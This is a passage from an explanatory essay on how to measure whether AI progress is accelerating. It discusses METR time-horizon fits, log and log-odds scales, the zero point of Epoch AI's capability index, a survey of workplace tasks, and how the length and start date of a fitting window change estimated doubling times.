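Percentiles don't have this problem, because taking logs leaves the order of the outcomes unchanged. The median horizon is the same whether one finds it before or after converting. *The Customer Is the Builder* resamples the models 10,000 times and reports the 5th to 95th percentiles of the paths and of the dates on which they reach a working day, week, month and year. The median needs no correction for a question such as when the horizon will pass 167 hours.

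### Whether the trend is straight in logs

Kwa and colleagues fitted an exponential to 12 frontier models released between 2019 and 2025 and found an R² of at least 0.96, meaning that the fit accounted for at least 96% of the variation in log horizons. Linear and hyperbolic curves fitted poorly. The high R² is unsurprising, since almost any steady rise over many doublings produces one. It also can't be compared with the R² of a line fitted to horizons in minutes, which measures the share of variation explained in minutes rather than in log horizons.

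It is fairer to compare both curves in the same unit. When the exponential is fitted to minutes for the six models, its squared error is 6% of the straight line's, and both curves have the same number of parameters. The exponential therefore fits better even on the scale that favors the straight line.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the test to other kinds of task, using nine existing benchmarks and data on Tesla's self-driving software. Doubling times ranged from about three months for competition mathematics to about 20 months for self-driving. Growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any domain. METR describes the individual results as noisy, and many task lengths were estimates, so the agreement across domains is stronger evidence than any one curve.

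An S-shaped curve that will level off later is harder to rule out. METR rejects it because the horizon has shown no sign of slowing, and because the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential, so small changes in the data greatly change the predicted ceiling. This sensitivity is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling, but it doesn't show that there isn't one.

METR's own doubling times are a stronger reason for doubt, because they get shorter as the starting date gets later. If this is more than noise, the trend curves upward even on a log scale, and a single log slope averages a changing rate.

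### Whether difficulty rises with the logarithm of task length

Logarithms may be convenient for fitting without being a natural scale for ability. They would be a natural scale if each doubling of task length made a task harder by the same amount. Kwa and colleagues assumed this rather than deriving it, by defining a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. They then found that this measure predicted average success rates well, with an R² of about 0.8.

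*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a forum post, offers a reason why it might hold. In the Bradley–Terry model of contests, each player has a strength, and the odds that A beats B are the ratio of their strengths. The post treats a task as the model's opponent. A longer task has more subtasks, and so a greater chance of containing a very hard one. Let the task draw n_T random numbers, one for the difficulty of each subtask, and let the model draw n_M from the same distribution. The model succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest. Since each of the n_M + n_T numbers is equally likely to be the highest of all,

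p(success) = n_M / (n_M + n_T) = σ(log n_M − log n_T)

If n_T is proportional to the task's length, this is METR's success curve with β = 1, and n_M is proportional to the horizon. Doubling the horizon then doubles the odds of success on every task, so equal ratios between horizons correspond to equal steps in ability.

The predicted value of β is 1. For the 14 AI models in the post, fitted values average 0.86 and range from 0.71 for GPT-2 to 1.13 for GPT-3.5. The post attributes the shortfall to noise in the task lengths, which flattens the curves. This explanation is plausible given how much noise METR later found, but it makes the prediction hard to refute.

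The post responded to Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which fits a simpler model to the same data. Ord treats a long task as a chain of equally difficult short subtasks, in which failing any subtask means failing the whole task. The chance of success therefore halves each time the task lengthens by one horizon. For an AI system with a one-hour horizon, the two models' predictions differ mainly on long tasks.

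| Task length | Success, Bradley–Terry | Success, constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% | 25% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 6% |
| 8 hours | 11% | 0.4% |

The two models also give different predictions for the 80% horizon, which should be 4 times shorter than the 50% horizon under Bradley–Terry and 3.1 times shorter under a constant failure rate. Kwa and colleagues found it to be 4 to 6 times shorter. This favours Bradley–Terry, though noise in the task lengths would widen the gap between the two horizons under either model.

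Ord replied that the constant failure rate is a first approximation and that he expects better models to beat it. He suggested a chain of subtasks with varying difficulty. The dispute matters little for the choice of scale. In Ord's model, doubling the horizon halves the failure rate per minute, so ratios are again the natural unit.

Both accounts assume that longer tasks are harder, which isn't true everywhere. METR found almost no relationship between length and difficulty in video understanding, where Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR excluded benchmarks where, for most models, doubling the task length raised the odds of failure by less than a factor of 1.28. With a relationship that weak, a model's horizon would grow almost sevenfold if its odds of success doubled, compared with about 2.2-fold on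 METR's software tasks. The logarithm of the horizon would rise steeply mainly because length has so little effect on difficulty, not because of a large gain in ability.

Even on the software tasks, difficulty doesn't rise evenly with the logarithm of task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the logarithm of task length with a flexible curve, the same for all models, and fitted its shape to the data. The curve was close to a straight line in log time except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, meaning that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

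Their two models predicted results on unseen task families better than the straight-line version on all 12 scores. Much of the gain came from six AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models the evidence was too weak to show which method predicted better. If the flat stretch is real, it matters for the rate because about 3.1 of the 6.5 doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 lie below 30 minutes, nearly all of them in the part of the scale where a doubling takes little added ability.

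This problem affects the log trend less than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian's method also estimates each model's ability directly from its results on every task. After rescaling, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that the flat stretch affects too few tasks to distort an estimate based on the whole suite. METR's log slope may therefore be a good measure of how fast ability is rising, even where it is a poor measure of growth in task length. But this kind of ability score is not measured in minutes and has no true zero.

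## When a logarithm of a capability score has no fixed meaning

OpenAI's GPT-4 scores about 126 on the ECI, and its GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 167. Astra's score is 33% higher, but that doesn't mean it is 33% more capable, because Epoch AI chose where to put the scale's zero. If it had subtracted 100 from every score, Astra's would be 160% higher than GPT-4's. A line fitted to the logarithm of the ECI estimates percentage growth in the score, so its slope also depends on where the zero is.

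### Ratio scales and interval scales

Time horizons are on a ratio scale, which has a true zero, so "twice as long" means the same in minutes as in hours. Temperature in degrees Celsius is the usual example of an interval scale, which has no true zero. Warming from 10 °C to 20 °C doubles the Celsius figure, but it is a 36% rise in Fahrenheit (50 to 68 degrees) and a 3.5% rise in kelvin (283 to 293). Ratios of differences are the same on all three scales, so the step from 10 °C to 20 °C is twice the step from 20 °C to 25 °C in each.

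The ECI is meant to be an interval scale. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as a gain from 140 to 150, although the first is an increase of 10% and the second an increase of 7%.

The scale's zero point has already moved. Ho and colleagues originally set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a benchmark of commonsense questions about what a pronoun refers to. The current procedure, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, first makes the difficulties of all benchmarks sum to zero, then shifts and stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. The upper anchor has also changed slightly. At launch, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* assigned 150 to GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, but a later Epoch AI table assigns it to the high setting.

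Ho and colleagues gave the two anchor models scores of 1.81 and 2.65. On the ECI, these models are set at 130 and 150, so one unit on Ho and colleagues' scale equals about 24 ECI points, and a score of zero on their scale corresponds to about 87 on the ECI.

### What moving the zero does to the acceleration ratio

The acceleration ratio is the slope after a breakpoint divided by the slope before it. When the line is fitted to the scores themselves, neither a new zero nor a new unit affects this ratio. Suppose every score y becomes p + qy, with q positive. The average becomes p + qȳ, so p cancels out of each score's distance from the average, and the least-squares formula gives

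new slope = Σ(x − x̄) · q(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)² = q · old slope

Both slopes are multiplied by q, so q cancels in their ratio. Epoch AI's estimate that ECI progress sped up by about 90% in 2024 is such a ratio, so different anchor values would not have changed it.

Logarithms also tolerate a new unit, because log(qy) = log q + log y and the constant log q doesn't affect the slope. But log(p + y) can't be split up in this way. If a score y rises by b points a year and the zero is at c, the natural logarithm of y − c rises by b/(y − c) a year. The acceleration ratio in logs is therefore approximately

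(b₂/b₁) · (y₁ − c)/(y₂ − c)

where b₁ and b₂ are the slopes in points before and after the breakpoint, and y₁ and y₂ are typical scores in the two periods. Since later scores are higher, the second factor is below 1, and it shrinks as the zero moves up towards the scores.

Three models are enough to show the size of the effect. GPT-4 (14 March 2023) scores 125.8, o1 (17 December 2024) scores 142.7 and GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) scores 167. Progress was 9.6 points a year from GPT-4 to o1 and 14.2 points a year from o1 to Astra. The second rate is 1.48 times the first, and this ratio is the same wherever the scale's zero is placed. The table gives the results in logs.

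| Position of the zero on the ECI | Growth a year, GPT-4 to o1 | Growth a year, o1 to Astra | Acceleration ratio in logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 4.2% | 5.7% | 1.36 |
| 0, Epoch AI's present choice | 7.4% | 9.6% | 1.29 |
| 87, roughly the original zero | 22.8% | 23.6% | 1.03 |
| 100 | 33.1% | 30.1% | 0.92 |
| 125 | 479% | 66% | 0.29 |

The same three scores show an acceleration, almost steady growth or a slowdown, depending on where the scale's zero is set, a choice that has nothing to do with AI. Setting the zero at 100 would also exclude some weaker models, because negative numbers have no logarithm. Meta's Llama 2-7B, which scores 94 in Epoch AI's table, would have a negative score.

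The problem also appears with two scales that researchers have used. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at 1.60, o1 at 2.28 and GPT-5 at 2.65. In a linear calculation, progress after o1 was 1.50 times as fast as before it. Calculated from logs, the ratio is 1.17 on their scale and 1.37 after conversion to the ECI's anchors, although the benchmark results are the same.

The ratio of 1.48 illustrates the arithmetic but is a poor estimate of how much progress sped up, because its three scores come from different editions of Epoch AI's table, and Epoch AI re-estimates every model when new results arrive. The edition that lists GPT-4 at 125.8 lists o1 at 142.28, which would raise the ratio to 1.55. That edition also gives GPT-4 an interval from 114.6 to 132.7, which is wider than the gain from GPT-4 to o1.

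### Scores between 0% and 100%

A percentage score on a single benchmark has a true zero, but it also has a ceiling, which causes a different problem for logarithms. Suppose the best score rises from 5% to 50% in one year and to 95% in the next.

| Measure | Change in the first year | Change in the second year | Acceleration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 45 percentage points | 45 percentage points | 1 |
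| Natural log of the score | 2.30 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Natural log of the failure rate | −0.64 | −2.30 | 3.6 |
| Log-odds | 2.94 | 2.94 | 1 |

Progress appears to have nearly stopped when measured by the logarithm of the score, because a score of 50% can at most double. But the rate of progress appears to have more than tripled when measured by the logarithm of the failure rate. The choice between counting successes and counting failures is arbitrary, so a measure of speed shouldn't depend on it.

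Log-odds avoid this. The odds of success are the probability of success, p, divided by the probability of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). In the example, the odds go from 1:19 to 1:1 to 19:1. Counting failures instead of successes reverses the sign of the log-odds but does not change their size.

Raw scores and log-odds agree here because the example is symmetrical around 50%, but they usually don't. A rise from 50% to 65% and a rise from 80% to 95% are both 15 percentage points, but the first adds 0.62 to the log-odds and the second adds 1.56.

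The ECI is built from log-odds. Rearranging Epoch AI's formula gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α(C − D)

so each additional ECI point adds the same amount, α, to the log-odds on a given benchmark. Ten points multiply the odds of success by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on the steeper ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

Ho and colleagues' capability scores rise roughly in line with the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so the ECI corresponds to the log horizon, and the logarithm of the ECI corresponds to the logarithm of the log horizon. That second logarithm has no fixed meaning, even though the time horizon has a true zero, because switching from minutes to hours shifts every log horizon by a constant.

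Log-odds also have weaknesses. They are infinite at 0% and 100%, and very sensitive to small changes in scores near those limits. A rise from 98% to 99%, which is one question on a 100-question benchmark, counts as much as a rise from 50% to 67%. Epoch AI reduces this problem by replacing scores outside the range 0.1% to 99.9% with the nearest limit, and by including only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Guessing and faulty questions also distort log-odds, and scores on multiple-choice tests need rescaling so that 0% means no ability.

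### One survey with two very different rates

A large survey of AI performance on ordinary work shows how far apart two correct rates can be. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked workers to grade AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. The study came out in April, and the figures below are from its July revision.

The tasks came from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in their jobs. The researchers used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time, and GPT-5 to write realistic examples of them. They then collected answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. Participants with at least six months' experience in the occupation each graded five answers to the same example, without being told that AI had written them, and estimated how long the task would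 take a person. After quality checks, 60,845 grades for 12,078 examples remained. A grade of 7 or more on the nine-point scale meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

For the best models of each period, Mertens and colleagues fitted

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + δ·R − β·log₁₀ T

where p is the probability of a grade of 7 or more, R is the model's release date in years and T is the task's length. The yearly gain in log-odds is δ, and β is the loss in log-odds when a task becomes ten times longer. This one equation gives two rates.

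- At a fixed task length, the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, depending on the length.
- At a fixed success rate, the length of task that models can do doubles every 2.7 months.

The equation also explains the gap. At a fixed success rate, a yearly gain of δ offsets an increase of δ/β in log₁₀ T, so the doubling time is 0.301·β/δ years. At a fixed length, the natural logarithm of the failure rate falls by δ·p a year, so the halving time is about 0.693/(δ·p) years. The published rates are consistent with a δ of about 0.42 and a β of about 0.31. With these values, the feasible task length grows more than a thousandfold in the time it takes the failure rate on a task to fall from 40% to 20%.

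The doubling time is so short because β is small, meaning models did almost as well on long tasks as on short ones. When the curve is nearly flat, a small improvement at every length greatly increases the task length at which the curve crosses 60%. Mertens and colleagues found a β of 1.08 when they re-analysed the data of Kwa and colleagues. With that β and the same yearly gain in log-odds, the task length would double every nine months instead of every 2.7.

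They therefore prefer to measure speed by the change in success rates. They point out that an almost flat curve that barely moved would have an extremely short doubling time, even with almost no additional automation. Their stricter quality standards support this preference.

| Standard | Failure rate halves every | Task length doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 2.2–2.8 years | 2.7 months |
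| As good as an average worker | 2.3–3.1 years | 2.4 months |
| Better than an average worker | 3.2–4.5 years | 1.6 months |

Mertens and colleagues describe progress as faster at the stricter standards. The doubling times are shorter at those standards, but the failure rates halve more slowly.

The halving time also depends on p. With a δ of 0.42, it is 3.3 years when models succeed half the time and approaches 1.7 years as their success rate nears 100%. In this equation, only δ gives a single rate of progress that holds for every task length and date.

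The flat curve may partly reflect the survey's design. Every task had to fit into a self-contained text prompt, models had to answer in at most 700 words, and participants' estimates of task length contain errors, which flatten the curve. Mertens and colleagues calculate that these errors could explain the whole difference from Kwa and colleagues' slope only if estimates were typically off by a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausible. They suspect the kind of task matters more, because software tasks tend to have a definite right answer, unlike much other work.

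### Whether capability has a correct vertical axis

A more sweeping objection is that no vertical axis shows how fast capability itself is growing. It can be set out in five steps.

1. To say that progress has sped up is to compare two gains, which requires a scale where equal distances are equal gains in capability.
2. Tests measure performance on tests. A higher score is good evidence that a model is more capable, but doesn't show by how much.
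3. If only the order of the models is known, any transformation that preserves the order is equally legitimate, and such transformations can turn a steady trend into an accelerating or a slowing one.
4. Statistical models such as the ECI get equal intervals only by assuming a particular curve between capability and test scores.
5. Whether capability is accelerating is therefore partly a matter of convention.

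The third step is mathematical. If four successive models score 1, 2, 3 and 4, the scores rise steadily, their exponentials rise faster and faster, and their logarithms rise more and more slowly. All three scales rank the models in the same order.

The second step applies even to measures with a true zero. In METR's later figures, the 50% horizon is 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (down from 320 in the January table) and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to minutes, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress in AI before it. Hardly anyone believes this, so even people who rely on time horizons must judge capability on some other scale.

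Ho and colleagues provide direct evidence for the fourth step. They replaced their S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. On the S-shaped curve, going from 80% to 95% takes 2.5 times the gain in capability that going from 50% to 65% does, while on the straight line both take the same gain. The straight line predicted scores about as well as the S-shaped curve, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864, so the data don't show which is right.

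One reply is that the exact shape of the curve matters less than whether all benchmarks share it, apart from differences in difficulty and slope. Say they do, and the step from 20% to 50% is as large as the step from 50% to 80% on every benchmark. If the capability scale is then bent so that points higher up count for more, the upper step becomes larger than the lower one on every benchmark. But the difference is greater on WeirdML, where the two steps cover 35 points on the capability scale, than on ARC-AGI, where they cover 13, so the curves no longer share a shape. Requiring a shared shape therefore rules out bending the scale. Only the zero and the unit are left to convention, and neither affects the acceleration ratio in a linear fit.

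This reply is correct but limited. There is little reason to expect chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks to share a curve, and the data are too sparse for a good test of whether they do. Ho and colleagues had scores for only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

Developers design new benchmarks to separate the models available at the time, and many recent benchmarks require several steps of reasoning. If these benchmarks separate reasoning models especially sharply, part of the 2024 speed-up may come from the change in tests. Epoch AI estimates a slope for each benchmark, which should correct for this, but the correction again relies on a shared curve.

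The objection is weaker against large changes than against small ones. The acceleration in the example with GPT-4, o1 and Astra would disappear if a point gained after o1 represented, on average, a third less capability than a point gained before it, which is quite possible. If the acceleration ratio were 5, each later point would have to represent, on average, only a fifth as much capability, and a critic would need a reason to believe that the scale is so distorted.

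Others defend these scales by pointing to what they predict. Ho and colleagues' capability scores predicted time horizons better than most single benchmarks did, with an R² of 0.85 compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. This is good evidence that the index measures something general, but it doesn't establish that the scale has equal intervals, because replacing every score with its exponential and adjusting the formula would give identical predictions. The more relevant finding is that the scores have a linear relationship with the logarithm of the time horizon, even though the two measures were constructed in different ways.

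Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is an external measure with a true zero. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Ten ECI points correspond to about 12 times as much compute on average, but the figure ranges from about 8 to 33 times across the families. Compute also measures what developers put into a model rather than what the model can do, so a tenfold increase could produce a larger gain in real ability at one level than at another.

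Economic value is closer to what most people care about, and money has a true zero. But revenue and productivity also depend on prices, competition and how quickly firms adopt the technology. Mertens and colleagues avoid some of these influences in their survey by asking whether an answer would be acceptable at work, though they stress that their results show capability and not adoption.

Even then, the appropriate scale depends on the use. For a firm with a thousand separate tasks, each extra percentage point of success means ten more tasks done, whether the rate rises from 50% to 51% or from 98% to 99%. For a firm that needs 50 steps in a row to succeed, with independent failures, a rise from 50% to 51% per step leaves the chance of finishing near zero, while a rise from 98% to 99% increases it from 36% to 61%.

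## How the length of the fitting window changes the rate

Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon would have had to double about five times to reach one working month. Those doublings would take 976, 650 or 440 days at METR's three doubling times from January 2026, depending only on how far back the fit goes.

### METR's rates by start date

| Models released | Doubling time in days, old task suite | Doubling time in days, January 2026 suite | Doublings a year, January suite |
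|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 (162 to 223) | 196.5 | 1.9 |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 (129 to 211) | 130.8 (107 to 161) | 2.8 |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | 4.1 |

The brackets show 95% intervals, which METR published for only three of the six figures. METR measured 14 models on the January suite, and 11 of them set a record. Two of the 11 are versions of GPT-4 from 2023, so the fit since 2024 uses about nine models. For the fit since 2019, METR added GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, using their scores from the old suite.

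The table predates METR's correction of March 2026, after which the rates since 2019 and 2023 hardly moved.

The doubling times of 88.6 and 196.5 both lie outside the interval for the fit since 2023. METR's intervals describe how much the estimate might change with a new set of tasks, but not with a different start date. The start date also affects the estimate more than some better-known concerns about the data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how uncertainty in human task times affects the doubling times, including for tasks that no human completed. No variation changed a doubling time by as much as 10%, whereas moving the start from 2019 to 2024 cuts it by 55%.

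The new suite left the doubling time since 2019 almost unchanged but shortened the other two by about a fifth. This is partly because three early scores were the same in both versions, and partly because short windows are more sensitive to any change in the scores.

### Why short windows are noisy

Suppose the errors in the scores are independent and have a standard deviation of σ. The standard error of a least-squares slope is then σ divided by the square root of Σ(x − x̄)². For n models spaced evenly over a window of length L, that sum equals L²·n(n + 1)/(12(n − 1)), which gives

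standard error of the slope = (σ/L) · √(12(n − 1)/(n(n + 1)))

With many models, the square root is close to √(12/n). If developers release models at a fixed pace, halving the window also halves n, so the standard error grows by a factor of 2 × √2, or about 2.8. With only a few models, the factor is a little smaller.

The table shows the formula's results for a true doubling time of 131 days, with one model every three months and an error of half a doubling in each score. METR's intervals imply an error of roughly that size.

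| Window | Models | Standard error (doublings a year) | 95% range of the estimated doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 17 | 0.10 | 122 to 141 |
| 2 years | 9 | 0.26 | 111 to 160 |
| 1 year | 5 | 0.63 | 91 to 235 |
| 6 months | 3 | 1.41 | 66 to no practical limit |

A one-year window could therefore give a doubling time of 91 days or of nearly eight months, even if the trend had not changed. Six months of data provide almost no information about the rate.

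The same formula gives a rough interval for METR's fit to models released since 2024. If nine models were spread evenly between the releases of GPT-4o in May 2024 and Opus 4.5, the estimated rate would have a standard error of about 0.34 doublings a year. This gives an interval of 76 to 106 days around the published doubling time of 88.6 days. Independent errors of this size are therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference between 88.6 and 131 days.

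Errors that grow with task length change the slope of the fitted line without adding visible scatter. METR had human times for only five of the 31 tasks in its January suite that take eight hours or more. If overestimated task lengths inflated the estimated rate since 2024 by 50%, the true doubling time would be 133 days.

### Why long windows are out of date

A long window gives a precise answer, but to a question about the past. If the true rate changed within the window, the fitted slope is an average of old and new rates. For densely and evenly spaced models, the weights in that average follow from integrating the least-squares formula by parts. Let u be the position within the window, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Then

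fitted slope = average of the rate at u, with weight 6u(1 − u)

The weight peaks at 1.5 in the middle of the window and falls to zero at both ends, so the pace of progress in the window's last few weeks has almost no effect on the fitted rate.

When the rate of progress rises steadily, the fitted slope equals the rate at the middle of the window, because the fit weights the rates on either side symmetrically. The estimate is therefore out of date by half the window's length (L/2). For example, if progress speeds up steadily from 2 to 4 doublings a year over two years, a line fitted to those two years gives 3 doublings a year.

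A sudden change works differently. Suppose the rate changes without any jump in the scores, and a fraction f of the window lies after the change. Adding up the weights over that last part gives

share of the change in the fitted slope = f²(3 − 2f)

Here is what an analyst would see after the doubling time had dropped overnight from 200 days to 100.

| Time since the change | Two-year window: share of the change | Doubling time shown (days) | One-year window: share of the change | Doubling time shown (days) |
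|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4% | 192 | 16% | 173 |
| 6 months | 16% | 173 | 50% | 133 |
| 12 months | 50% | 133 | 100% | 100 |
| 18 months | 84% | 108 | 100% | 100 |
| 24 months | 100% | 100 | 100% | 100 |

After six months, a two-year window still gives a doubling time of 173 days, so an analyst who relied on it could report in good faith that progress had barely sped up.

METR's fit to models since 2019 gives a much slower rate still, with a doubling time of 196.5 days. If the rate changed in May 2024, about 22% of the window up to Opus 4.5 lies after the change. With evenly spaced models, the fitted slope would reflect 13% of the change in rate. METR's models are concentrated towards the end of the window, which raises that share to about a fifth. The fit since 2019 is therefore compatible with a much faster rate in 2025.

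The best window balances these two errors. Suppose the rate rises by one doubling a year every year, which is roughly how fast it would have to rise to go from METR's slowest rate to its fastest in two years. The lag then makes the fitted rate too low by 0.25 doublings a year in a six-month window, 0.5 in a one-year window, 1 in a two-year window and 2 in a four-year window. When this error is combined with the standard errors above, the total is smallest for a window of about 14 months. If the rate rises half as fast, the best length is about 19 months, and if it doesn't rise at all, the longest window is best. Choosing the best length therefore requires knowing how fast the rate is changing, which nobody knows before estimating it.

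### How much the end points count

The zero weights at the ends of the window are consistent with the earlier finding that the first and last models affect the slope most, because the weights apply to the pace of progress and the earlier finding applies to individual scores. A recent change of pace barely affects the line because it has had little time to raise any score, whereas a wrong or truly exceptional score for the last model has its full effect.

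With evenly spaced models, raising the last score by one unit raises the slope by

6(n − 1)/(L · n(n + 1))

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview appeared to be six months of progress in only two on the company's own version of the ECI. He argues that a single data point should have a minimal effect on the best guess of the trend, but the size of the effect depends on the length of the fitting window. If there is a model every three months and the last one is four months ahead of the trend, it raises the fitted rate by 3% in a four-year window, 9% in a two-year window and 27% in a one-year window.

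Claude Opus 4.6's score has an interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", as quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI. If Opus 4.6 is the last model in a fit to METR's record-setting models, moving its score from the bottom of the interval to the top raises the estimated rate by about 0.6 doublings a year when the fit starts with GPT-4 in March 2023, 1.4 when it starts with GPT-4o, and 2.9 when it starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The last increase is as large as the whole rate METR measured since 2023.

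The start of the window affects the slope as much as the end does. GPT-2 is the only model from 2019, far from the average release date, and its horizon is hard to measure. In its note on limitations, METR says that the slope is much the same whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds. That sixfold difference changes the rate since 2019 by only about 13%, because the window is long.

Missing models also distort the rate most when they fall near the end of the window. In a September 2026 copy of its tracker, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. It also warned against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable models. Given these gaps and the warning about values above 16 hours, any window that ends in mid-2026 has few dependable scores near its end.

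### Expanding, rolling and weighted windows

An expanding window has a fixed start date and includes every model released since then. The windows for METR's fits starting in 2019, 2023 and 2024 all expand when METR updates the fits. As a window expands, the estimated rate becomes more precise but less sensitive to changes in the pace of progress, because each additional year is a smaller fraction of the window.

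Forecasters also use expanding windows to test how well a curve predicts later data, rather than how well it fits data it has already used. In its comparison of trend curves, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, measured its error on later scores, added one observation and repeated the process. The first training window ended in January 2024 for METR's time horizon and in June 2024 for the ECI. The main test was the error over the following six months, a compromise between forecasting far enough ahead to be useful and having enough later data to check against. The early rounds have only four or five models, so they are subject to the noise of a short window.

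Rolling windows have a fixed length, such as two years, and move forward in time. Their estimates don't become slower to reflect recent changes as the record grows. However, the rate can change because an old model drops out of the window, even if no new one has appeared. A run of rising estimates is also weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems. Two-year windows that end a month apart share 23 of their 24 months, so one unusual score can affect many estimates in a row.

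Short rolling windows are common in reports of company revenue. Todd puts the revenue growth of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in early 2026. This acceleration may partly reflect Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing by about 10 times a year and OpenAI by 3 to 4 times. If a company with 95% of revenue grows 3.5-fold a year and a company with the other 5% grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 3.8-fold in the first year, 4.3-fold in the second and 5.5-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate has changed. A frontier series could show the same effect if the record passes from a slower developer to a faster one.

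Todd also reports that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first three months of 2026. This is one quarter's tripling raised to the fourth power. Annualising also compounds errors, so if the quarterly growth factor is 10% too high by chance, the yearly factor is 46% too high.

Weighted windows avoid a sharp cut-off by giving older models less influence. Exponential weighting, a common choice, halves a model's weight with every H months of age. With a long history of evenly spaced models, the fitted slope on a steadily curving trend is out of date by 2.9H, the same lag as an equally weighted window of length 5.8H. A half-life of six months therefore has the same lag as an equally weighted window of nearly three years. Old models keep their influence because their great distance from the average date partly offsets their small weights. For the same lag, exponential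 weighting also has a standard error about 15% larger than equal weighting. Its advantage is that the estimate doesn't jump suddenly when an old model drops out of the window.

### Choosing the start date after seeing the data

Analysts calculate the standard error as if they had fixed the window in advance, but they often look at the plot first and start the fit where the points begin to rise more steeply.

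Choosing between even two fitting windows can bias the result. In the earlier example, the trend is a steady 2.8 doublings a year, with a model every three months and errors of half a doubling. If an analyst fits one line to the last two years and another to the last year, then reports the steeper one, the reported rate is on average 0.23 doublings a year too high, or 8%. If the analyst also considers the last six months, the average excess grows to 0.64 doublings a year, or 23%. This happens even though progress hasn't sped up and each of the three fits is unbiased on its own. Someone who wanted to show a slowdown could exaggerate one just as easily by reporting the shallowest fit. Formal breakpoint tests have to allow for the same kind of search.

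A start date is more trustworthy if it marks an event outside the series, such as the first release of a new kind of model, or if the analyst announced it before the later scores came in. Neither safeguard is perfect, because several events are usually plausible and people tend to remember the one that coincides with a bend in the line.

### Plotting the rate against the start date

The better practice is to fit the line from every possible start date, keeping the end date fixed, and plot the fitted rate and its uncertainty interval against the start date. Readers can then see whether a published rate is typical or comes from an unusual choice of start date.

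The table gives the numbers for such a plot. It uses the six models from earlier sections and GPT-4o, which METR measured at about five minutes on the January suite. Every fit ends with Opus 4.5. The ranges again assume independent errors of half a doubling.

| First model in the fit | Models | Doubling time (days) | Rough 95% range (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 7 | 131 | 114 to 153 |
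| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 6 | 104 | 89 to 123 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 5 | 90 | 75 to 114 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 4 | 120 | 77 to 273 |
| o3, April 2025 | 3 | 158 | 80 to over 30 years |

Fits to these seven models nearly reproduce METR's doubling times of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, although METR's fits include additional models from 2024. In the table, the doubling time falls as the start moves from 2023 to May 2024, then rises again, a pattern that METR's three start dates can't show. Starting the fit in 2024 therefore gives close to the fastest rate available.

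Fits that begin in May 2024 give shorter doubling times because they include the step from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and leave out the flat year before it. Between those two models, the time horizon rose from five minutes to 60 in just over nine months, or one doubling every 80 days. Fits that begin in 2025 miss this step and give longer doubling times, but their ranges are so wide that they don't support a slowdown any more than a continued fast rate. The range for the fit that begins with Claude 3.7 Sonnet includes all three of METR's published doubling times.

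A plot like this shows how much a conclusion depends on the start date, though its estimates are not independent, because each window contains every window that starts later. The choice of start date hardly matters if the rate is roughly level across a wide span of start dates, but METR's series has no such span.

### Two readings of METR's table

One interpretation is that progress sped up in 2024, and that the fit since 2019 doesn't show this because most of its window lies before the change. In both the old and new task suites, fits that start later give shorter doubling times. Epoch AI also found a speed-up outside METR's tasks, in the ECI and in an index of mathematics benchmarks.

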